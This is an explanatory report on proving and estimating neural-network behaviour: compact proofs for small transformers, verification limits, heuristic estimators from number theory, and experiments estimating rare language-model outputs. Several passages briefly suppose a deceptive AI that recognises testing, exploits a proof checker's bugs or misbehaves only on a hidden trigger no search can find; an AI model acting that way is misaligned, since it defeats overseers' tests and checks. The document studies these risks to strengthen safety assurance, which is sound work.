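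The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. To shorten the proof, the team used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its task. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 31, 50 gets more than ten billion times as much attention as 31, and the network outputs 50. Inputs such as 50, 49, 49, 49 are harder, because the three 49s together get almost as much attention as the 50.

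This understanding reduces the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average of the input numbers' contributions. The last number has a special role because the network produces its answer at that position. In the other positions, the most damaging input fills every spare place with copies of the single most harmful number. So if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on all mixtures of them. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, and the proof assumes the worst order for each. This is called the cubic proof.

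Shorter proofs treat many numbers together. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can group all numbers that fall well below the largest. It then replaces the group with a hypothetical number that combines the group's worst features, even if no real number has them all. If the network would still answer correctly, the proof counts every input in the group as correct. If not, it counts them all as failures, although the network may get most of them right.

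Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies. The table gives four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Grouped numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Grouped numbers, with the cheapest bounds on small errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

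The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and it weakens the bound by less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs weaken it much more. The last proof in the table would be shorter than the one above it for a large enough network, but at this size it is barely shorter. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was usually tighter when the simple description fitted the network's attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network.

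None of the shorter proofs supports a worst-case claim. A proven accuracy of at least 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks make about 13,000 on average. To rule out any failing input by the coverage argument, the proof would have to bring p below one in 16.8 million.

### Why small errors add up in a proof

Much of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the weights that look like noise. The attention score from one number to another depends on a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple part, which they understood, and a small leftover. The proof then needs a limit on how much the product of the four leftovers can change the attention scores. In the network they studied most closely, the actual change is less than 1.85. A number's score exceeds that of the next smaller number by about 7 in the same units, so the leftovers have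 little effect.

Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices out, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. One shortcut is to find the most that each leftover matrix can stretch any vector. These maximums are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and multiplying them leads to a bound of 43. This bound allows for the possibility that the direction each matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. In random-looking matrices, such an alignment would be extremely unlikely, and the errors mostly cancel or fail to line up, but a proof must still allow for the alignment.

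Other shortcuts give very different bounds. The measure of each matrix's size that takes the least computation gives a bound of 2,732. That equals the lead a number would have over one about 390 places below it, on a scale with only 64 places. The team's best method gave 5.67. A version of it that would suit larger networks, because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gave 97. Switching to this version lowered the accuracy the team could prove for this network from 64% to 29%.

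All of this slack comes from one layer. The best bound, 5.67, is about three times the true figure. If each layer of a 30-layer network multiplied the slack by three, the final bound would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ times too large. A real proof might give a tighter bound by finding structure that keeps the errors small, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

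### What size of network can be verified in 2026?

The answer depends on the property. Most work on verifying networks concerns local robustness, for example whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Verification tools compete on such problems every year, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems and a limit of six hours per set. One set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A proof of local robustness around an image covers only that image and those that differ slightly from it. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

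Proofs about a network's behaviour on all its inputs have been limited to much smaller systems. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, and gives a formal proof for a type of layer that the max-of-K networks lacked. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses current verifiers to find a small part of a vision model that provably agrees with the whole model, but only over a limited region of inputs.

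In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds also warns against treating the rounded numbers in a computer as exact real numbers, since rounding errors can change what a model does. Some of the competing verifiers account for rounding, as do Gross and colleagues, but size is the greater obstacle. The cubic method would be feasible for a one-layer network like theirs with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20-token inputs, needing roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. But its central argument holds only for one attention layer, and language models have dozens of layers of several types.

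### The dispute over specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their systems' safety. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety requirements, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. The paper adds that testing is least reliable against an adversary, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A proof that covers every input doesn't depend on the testers finding the dangerous ones. The same reasoning applies to a deceptive model that recognises when it is being tested.

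Critics mostly accept this point about proofs but doubt that anyone can state the right theorem. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make a sequence only with a proof that it is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they can't specify which new sequences would be harmless. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers list the threats they worry about and examine each one directly.

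Supporters of proof can answer part of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require an exact world model. The model may leave some probabilities open, much as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does, and a machine could refuse any sequence whose risk might exceed a cautious limit. The developers of seL4 also argue that listing every assumption explicitly lets reviewers check a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

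These replies work best for narrow properties. A programmer could usefully prove that a synthesis machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Covering unknown pathogens is much harder. If the world model has to allow for every effect that biologists can't exclude, the machine may reject most new sequences, including useful ones. The comparison with seL4 is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can test and repair the assumption that a cache works correctly, but not the assumption that a model includes every way a molecule can harm a person.

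For the engineering assistant M, developers could avoid modelling the world by using the catastrophe detector C as the specification. They would then have to prove the precise statement that C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x. But if C is also a neural network, the proof has to account for the weights of both systems. The proof also wouldn't rule out catastrophes that C fails to recognise, so developers would still face the specification problem when building C.

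### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the labour of writing machine-checked proofs was a strong argument against relying on them. AI systems can now write very long ones, so producing them takes much less human work.

If proofs took less work, developers could remove many of the faults described above from ordinary software. The front end of CompCert and the start-up code of seL4 were outside the proofs largely because extending a proof takes so much work. The developers of seL4 believe they could in principle eliminate all their current assumptions about low-level code, and have already verified an earlier version of the start-up code. Easier proofs would also let developers replace some neural networks with verified programs. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but expects machine learning to remain better at the tasks it does best, so the risks from those systems would still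 need attention.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks each step, which is very useful if the AI might be deceptive. The checker may have bugs, though. Monniaux and Boulmé dismiss that risk for CompCert partly because its designers would not exploit such a bug on purpose, but nobody can assume this of a deceptive AI. People also still have to read the statement of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. A definition of "large-scale harm" would be far longer, and an error in it would pass the checker, just as the missing registers did in CompCert.

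An AI that formalises a known theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can start from a human proof. No one has a proof that a large network is safe, and a short one may not exist even if the network is safe. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, and the worst-case claim about M has the form "no input makes this circuit output 1". Unless two classes of problems called NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof system has short proofs for every true statement of this form. This result concerns the hardest circuits, and a trained network may be much easier to reason about. An AI might also shorten a proof by finding structure that human researchers have missed, but not in any part of the network that is just noise.

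Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case for such noise with a heuristic guarantee about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, holds a similar position and considers proof too strict a standard. A small test in their appendix shows what such an estimate would give. They filled the four leftover matrices 100 times with random numbers of the same typical size. The effect on the attention scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

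That estimate is much closer to the true figure of 1.85 than any of the proved bounds, but it is too low by about four standard deviations, so the real leftovers were not pure noise. Their errors tended to be larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum usually leads the rest by more, so training could leave more error there. Treating the leftovers as unrelated misses this pattern and underestimates the error. The proved bound of 5.67 is about three times the true figure, but it holds whatever patterns the leftovers contain.

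## Estimates in number theory that came before the proofs

Number theorists have long relied on the presumption of independence. Some of their estimates are about a century old, and later proofs have confirmed or contradicted them. Mathematics is therefore one of the few fields where people can check unproved estimates against certain answers. This comparison has limited relevance to AI safety, though, because an AI system, unlike the primes, could be shaped to mislead the people who study it.

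### Coin flips and the Riemann hypothesis

The Liouville function, written λ(n), is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers how to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

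One way to estimate the average of λ is to sample. If 520 of 1,000 random numbers have λ = +1 and 480 have λ = −1, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. Another way is to presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated. The estimate then starts at zero, and the same 1,000 values move it only to 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, because they are not treated as evidence about the remaining billion numbers.

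The presumption also gives a likely size for the true average. If N fair coin flips score +1 or −1 each, their total is typically about √N in size. For N = 2³⁰ that is 2¹⁵, so the average should be about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. Small cases fit this pattern. For example, the first 20 values of λ add up to −4, and √20 is about 4.5.

According to *Ergodicity of the Liouville system implies the Chowla conjecture* (2017), the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is true exactly when the total λ(1) + … + λ(n) grows more slowly than n^α for every α above 1/2. Totals of coin flips grow this way, so mathematicians had a reason to expect the result long before anyone could prove it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof has about 17 million lines in a language that a computer can check, and it passed all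 four machine checks that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem limits the rate of growth only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't fix the average at 2³⁰ exactly, but it does rule out a total that keeps growing like n^0.6.

Unlike fair coins, the signs lean towards −1. From n = 2, the running total stays at or below zero until n = 906,150,257, which fair coins would do roughly once in 40,000 attempts. Number theorists can derive this lean from the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The lean lowers the total by about 0.7√n, so the coin-flip estimate gives the right order of magnitude but misses a bias almost as large as the estimate itself. Extrapolating from examples would have done worse, because the first 900 million cases support George Pólya's false 1919 suggestion that the total never becomes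 positive again.

### What the proof leaves open

Before the proof, the Alignment Research Center wrote in a footnote that the independence of the values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This is too strong, because a small total does not imply independence. The total of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next.

Sarvadaman Chowla's 1965 conjecture does concern independence. It proposes that whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors should have no influence on the parity for its neighbours (Quanta Magazine, 2022). In the simplest case, λ(n) and λ(n + 1), which record this parity, should agree half the time in the long run. They agree in 10 of the 19 neighbouring pairs among the first 20 numbers. The full conjecture covers any fixed pattern of shifts, such as n, n + 2 and n + 7, and still appears to be open. *Improved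 bounds for multiplicative functions in almost all short intervals* (Menon, 2026) strengthened the proven results for a version averaged over many shifts. Mathematicians have therefore proved the estimate of the average's size without proving the independence assumption that suggested it.

Some estimates are still much stronger than the proven bounds. For example, probabilistic reasoning suggests that when a and q have no common factor, the first prime that leaves remainder a when divided by q is no larger than about q^(1+ε), for any small ε. Ford and Radziwiłł (2026), in *Sign changes of the Liouville function in arithmetic progressions*, recall that the generalized Riemann hypothesis gives only q^(2+ε). Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis needed for this bound. For q = 1,000,000, ignoring ε and constant factors, the proven bound is about a trillion, while the estimate is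 about a million.

### Cramér's random primes and Maier's theorem

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a random model of the primes. The model includes each whole number x above 2 in a random set with probability 1/ln x, which is roughly the share of primes among numbers near x. A statement that is almost certainly true of the random set is probably true of the primes.

The model needs corrections even for simple questions. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, in which x and x + 2 are both prime. Treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives a chance of 1/(ln x)² for each x, which adds up to about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on has a smaller effect in the other direction. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022)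 puts the net correction at about +30%. A more exact factor of 1.32 raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. The uncorrected calculation also gives about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Helmut Maier found a less obvious failure in 1985. In Cramér's model, the number of primes between x and x + (ln x)^λ, where λ is now a fixed exponent above 2, gets proportionally closer to (ln x)^(λ−1) as x grows. Maier proved that for the actual primes, however large x gets, some of these intervals contain more primes than this by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer by a fixed percentage. For λ = 2.7, the excess is about 1%.

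The cause is divisibility by small primes. The pattern of multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 repeats every 210 numbers. Among the ten numbers just after a multiple of 210, such as 211 to 220, only the first can be prime, since each of the others is divisible by one of these four primes. In the next ten, 221 to 230, four numbers have none of these divisors and so could be prime. Cramér's model gives almost the same expected number of primes for both groups.

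Maier replaced 210 with the product of all primes up to a limit close to ln x, and made a table whose rows were many intervals, each beginning just after a multiple of that product. Numbers at the same position in each row form an arithmetic progression, so theorems about progressions gave the number of primes at each position. Positions not divisible by any of the small primes are slightly more common than average for some interval lengths and slightly less common for others, so the average interval in the table had too many primes or too few.

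Andrew Granville corrected the model in 1995. His version first removes the multiples of every prime up to about ln x, then chooses at random from the remaining numbers, with a higher probability for each so that the overall density of primes stays the same. It reproduces Maier's deviations. It also raises Cramér's estimate of the largest gaps between neighbouring primes near x from about (ln x)² to at least 1.12 times that amount.

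A 1% error in a count of primes is small, but Cramér's model makes a large error in the probability of such a deviation. Under the model, deviations of 1% in these intervals almost certainly stop beyond some point, but in fact they occur infinitely often. An estimate can therefore be accurate about typical cases and badly wrong about rare ones, which are the cases that matter for catastrophic risk. The structure missing from the model was already known in 1923, when Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood used small primes to correct the estimate for twin primes. Maier showed the effect of small primes on these intervals 62 years later.

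### A program that revises its estimates

Number theorists decide informally when a random model applies and which corrections it needs. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator that makes these decisions by fixed rules. G(Y | arguments) denotes its estimate of a quantity Y. The list of arguments may be empty at first, and each addition can change the estimate. A proof is an argument strong enough to put a firm limit on the estimate.

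The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ shows how such revisions work. Treating the positions of fourth powers and of sums of two fourth powers as unrelated gives a 2.8% chance that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. Checking the case where a is 6 and b is no larger, and finding no solution, lowers this to 2.3%. Doubling or tripling the numbers in a solution gives another solution, so solutions for different values of a are not independent, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%. Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, and including this raises it to 2.2%. Fermat had proved that no solution exists, so all five estimates correctly gave a solution a low probability, although the last two corrections moved the estimate away from zero.

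The same method does worse on cubes. It gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, with about three expected for a and b up to a million, but the equation has none. A solution would generate infinitely many others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So the chances for different values of a are not independent, and if no small solution exists, no solution exists.

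For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the method again predicts infinitely many solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988. The smallest example is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The method gave near-certainty in both cases but was right in only one. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities measure only the role of chance, assuming that nobody has overlooked a relation, and don't include the possibility that a new argument will change the calculation. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ for the failure of an AI system would have the same limitation.

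Proof can still be too strict a standard, as an example with billiard balls shows. If 15 frictionless balls start at random places on the left half of a table, treating them as independent gives almost exactly a 50% chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. To prove such an estimate for a large system, a mathematician would have to rule out every way the collisions might produce organised behaviour, including something like life.

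Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled the 105 open problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This shows how widely the method applies but is little evidence of its accuracy, because the problems are unsolved. They add that the figure deserves little weight without fixed rules for what counts as a good argument.

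### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such a program should have. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Its estimates should be consistent with proofs, so if an argument proves that Y is at least zero, its estimate of Y must not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments or changing their order should not affect its estimates. When no argument relates two quantities, its estimate of their product should be the product of its estimates of each.

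A logical formula with three clauses shows the last property at work. Take five variables, each true or false, and the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or d or e) and (not b or not d or e).

Each clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it is true 7/8 of the time. If the clauses are independent, all three are true with probability (7/8)³, or about 0.67. But the first clause can fail only when a is false, and the second only when a is true, so they never fail together. The probability that both are true is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 3/4, which lowers the estimate for all three to 3/4 × 7/8, or about 0.656.

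The first and third clauses can't fail together either, because the first fails only if b is false and the third only if b is true. Among the settings that satisfy the first clause, each of the other two is true 6/7 of the time. If we assume the clauses are not related in any other way, the estimate is 7/8 × 6/7 × 6/7, or 0.643. An argument about d shows that the second and third clauses can't fail together, so the exact answer is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625 (20 of the 32 settings).

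Presuming independence can produce larger errors. In a small circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, treating every gate as independent gives a 47% chance of outputting 1, while the true figure is 25%. The estimate doesn't account for an input that two of the gates share.

A formula with five variables has only 32 settings to check, but each extra variable doubles that number. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a formula with three-variable clauses has a solution takes exponential time. This does not make it easy to count the solutions. When each clause has two variables, a computer can quickly find a solution if one exists, but counting the solutions is as hard as any problem in a large class with no known fast method. Estimates therefore remain useful for large formulas.

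No known program satisfies all six properties. The closest candidate that Christiano and colleagues describe is cumulant propagation, which satisfies all of them except respect for proofs. It tracks selected correlations through a calculation and sets the rest to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. If nobody has computed the correlation between X and Z, the method takes it to be zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative.

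In this case a better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For relations among many quantities, Christiano and colleagues know of no equally good guess that is fast to compute. Replacing every negative answer with zero would discard the information in the calculation and break the rule about sums.

### The no-coincidence principle

Estimating without proof would be pointless if some surprising facts had no explanation, because no argument could then correct the estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, rather than 10%, there should be some explanation, even if it isn't a proof.

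Chebyshev's bias supports the principle. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 are slightly more common than those leaving remainder 1. Number theorists later explained that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves should leave 3 more often. According to Christiano and colleagues, mathematicians probably took many decades to recognise this argument. An explanation may therefore exist long before anyone finds it, and a safety assessment has to be completed sooner than that.

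The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing such an output. A random circuit would therefore have this property with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

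The conjecture is that a fast program can check short explanations of this property. For every circuit that has the property, at least one explanation must pass the check, and for 99% of random circuits, no explanation can pass. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and so probably false. The weaker version allows explanations that are persuasive without being proofs.

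Some coincidences need no explanation. Hilton points out that 10 bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur by luck. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to be expected by luck in this way. If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center may lose confidence that neural networks have explanations in its sense and change its research direction.

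### True arguments that mislead

A valid heuristic argument can move an estimate away from the truth, whereas a valid proof never makes a true statement less credible. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, whose sum is estimated to be 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further from it than the old one.

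Someone who chooses the arguments can skew an estimate deliberately. For the average of the Liouville function λ, an advocate could present a million numbers for which λ is +1 and none for which it is −1. Every calculation would be correct, but the estimate would rise to about 0.0009, 30 times the size expected from coin flips. By presenting all the numbers with λ = +1, the advocate could push the estimate to about 0.5. The estimate would recover only as someone added the omitted values.

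Letting an opponent reply does not always solve the problem. Suppose a list contains one million 2s and two million −1s in an unknown order. The total is zero. One debater reveals a 2 at each turn and the other reveals a −1, so each pair of turns raises the estimate by 1. After a million turns each, the estimate is a million. It is wrong even though neither debater made an error, because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite version in which the estimate grows without limit although the true total is finite.

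A listener who knows how the arguments were chosen can correct for the selection. For example, if an advocate looked for the strongest case and found only a weak one, that weakness is evidence for the other side. An estimator that uses only the content of the arguments can't make this correction. Christiano and colleagues think the problem may affect only badly behaved quantities, but they can't say precisely which ones. If it affected quantities in general, they write, their whole project would be in doubt.

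### Errors that nobody can predict

The six properties don't settle what a reasonable estimate is, so *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator's errors should also be unpredictable. Under the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, a person's best guess at their future estimate must equal their present estimate, because anyone who expected to revise upwards should have done so already.

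For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculations, each of the 20 digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit, from √102, is 4, which will lower it to 90 again. But someone who has computed only the first digit should expect the estimate after the second to be 90.5, because they have no reason to think the digit will be high or low. In symbols,

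G(G(Y | both digits) | first digit) = G(Y | first digit).

The requirement suits a fixed list of arguments, but an advocate can still mislead by selecting which arguments to present. Anyone who knows that the advocate will present only numbers with λ = +1 can predict that the next revision will be upward.

Even for honest arguments, the formula is hard to use. A programmer could satisfy it artificially by making the estimator recognise questions about its own output and return the required answer. It also reveals little about the estimates, because every use of it involves the estimator's own code. The paper therefore tries a version that can be checked from outside the estimator. Over a stated collection of problems, the errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with the pieces of evidence used in the estimates.

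Linear regression, the standard way to find the best weighted combination of several predictors, would achieve this. But for a natural class of problems about products of random quantities, finding the exact weights is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. In another example, about sums of products of entries in a table of numbers, regression can give a negative estimate even when every entry is positive. The paper concludes that this version of the requirement is not the right one either, and leaves open how to state the principle.

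The rule about sums and respect for proofs have held up best, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes estimators that satisfy both and still give unreasonable answers. The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a goal for neural networks that is easier to test. The goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, is to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure at least as well as random sampling does.

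## Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Researchers can test the presumption of independence on a neural network more directly than on the primes, because they can run a small network billions of times and count the results. Wu and Hilton did this to compare four ways of estimating the probability of a rare output, one of which presumes independence.

### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Each model takes an input text, computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The same input always gives the same output, so the only randomness is in the choice of input. The task is to estimate the probability that a model outputs a given target token when the input is drawn from a specified distribution D.

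Each of these eight distributions produces texts of 21 to 34 tokens and chooses the tokens independently. One samples English words at their usual frequencies, another uses Spanish, and others produce hexadecimal characters or scraps of Python code. The texts are mostly gibberish, but anyone can compute the exact probability of each one. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

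To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hexadecimal texts, two of the models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so the researchers used all of them.

Each method had a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model runs. In that many random inputs, the most common targets would appear 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times. Random sampling would therefore usually give an estimate of zero.

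### Two methods that search for the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million produces the target. If a tester can draw those inputs 10,000 times as often, one draw in 100 succeeds. Each success counts as 1/10,000, so the average is still one in a million, but a few thousand draws are enough to measure it. In general, if the tester draws from a distribution S instead of the original distribution D, a success on input x counts as D(x)/S(x). The estimate is right on average for any S that gives every successful input some chance of being drawn.

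The first of Wu and Hilton's two versions, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, adjusts each position in the text separately. The program draws 256 inputs and uses the model's gradient to approximate, for every position and every token, how much the target's logit would rise if that token stood there. It multiplies the token's probability by e^(s/T), where s is the average rise and T is a tuning constant, and draws the next 256 inputs from the adjusted distribution. After 256 rounds, it averages the estimates. This works badly if the target depends on a combination of tokens. For example, if the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, the method cannot express that condition by adjusting each position separately.

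The second version, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores whole texts, making S(x) proportional to D(x) × e^(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the target's logit on input x. Drawing from this distribution directly would require a sum over every possible text, so the program takes a random walk instead. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a new token. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each text in proportion to S(x) in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Any other red-teaming method could be used in the same way, as long as someone can compute the corrections.

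A method that is right on average can still give unreliable individual estimates. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen when failures fall into separate groups and the search finds only one of them. Suppose two kinds of input each produce the target with probability 10⁻⁶. The search raises the first kind to one draw in 100 but lowers the second to one in ten million. In more than 99% of attempts, 65,536 draws include none of the second kind, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other attempts, a single draw of the second kind is weighted as ten successes and makes the estimate about 77 times too high. Bai and colleagues prove that their sampler is efficient for certain networks with Gaussian inputs, but it first has to locate the most probable failure in every group.

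### Two methods that extrapolate

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, record the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to those numbers, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They do not need any input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

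Quadratic Logit Decomposition presumes independence. It uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits in the last step. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way to reach the target.
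4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Treat a and b as independent, combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

With n at 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and count those inside the interval instead of checking the artificial activations one at a time.

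The gain depends on how much each of the two parts, a and b, affects the output. For example, when both parts are Gaussian and the target has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the method needs about 100 million runs if the output depends on a alone, the same as random sampling. It needs about 10,000 runs if the output depends equally on a and b, and about 28,000 if b counts twice as much as a.

The rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related. For instance, a and b might tend to be extreme on the same inputs. The method would then pair many extreme a's with ordinary b's and underestimate how often both are extreme.

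### Which method came closest

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. For errors of a factor of 100, the scores are 3.6 and 94. The loss therefore punishes false reassurance much more than false alarm.

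Several methods often gave estimates of zero, which would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose the constants a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to fit the true probabilities, leaving out the token being scored. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row shows the loss from using the best single estimate for every token, which is about the same as the loss from random sampling here.

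| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods, and all four beat random sampling, although the Gaussian baseline barely did. The random walk was the better search method on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. Even so, its loss was 1.48, the same as if every estimate were about four times too low or eleven times too high.

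The order changed on Spanish text, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the random walk on all three models. But when Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched the search methods. They attributed this to the presumption of independence, because more samples would have removed any error from an uneven split between a and b.

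### Why ARC wants methods that need no failing input

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiment, says the group is still more excited about extrapolation than about search. A search method works only if it finds an input that produces the rare output, and sometimes nobody can find one.

Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a text with a given hash. A search for an input that produces one particular output would find nothing, so it would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the bits as fair coin flips gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This is very probably close to correct if the inputs are random 20-token prompts. There are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts, so if the hash behaves randomly,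 roughly 10¹⁷ of them lead to each output. A deceptive model might likewise misbehave only on a trigger that no search can find.

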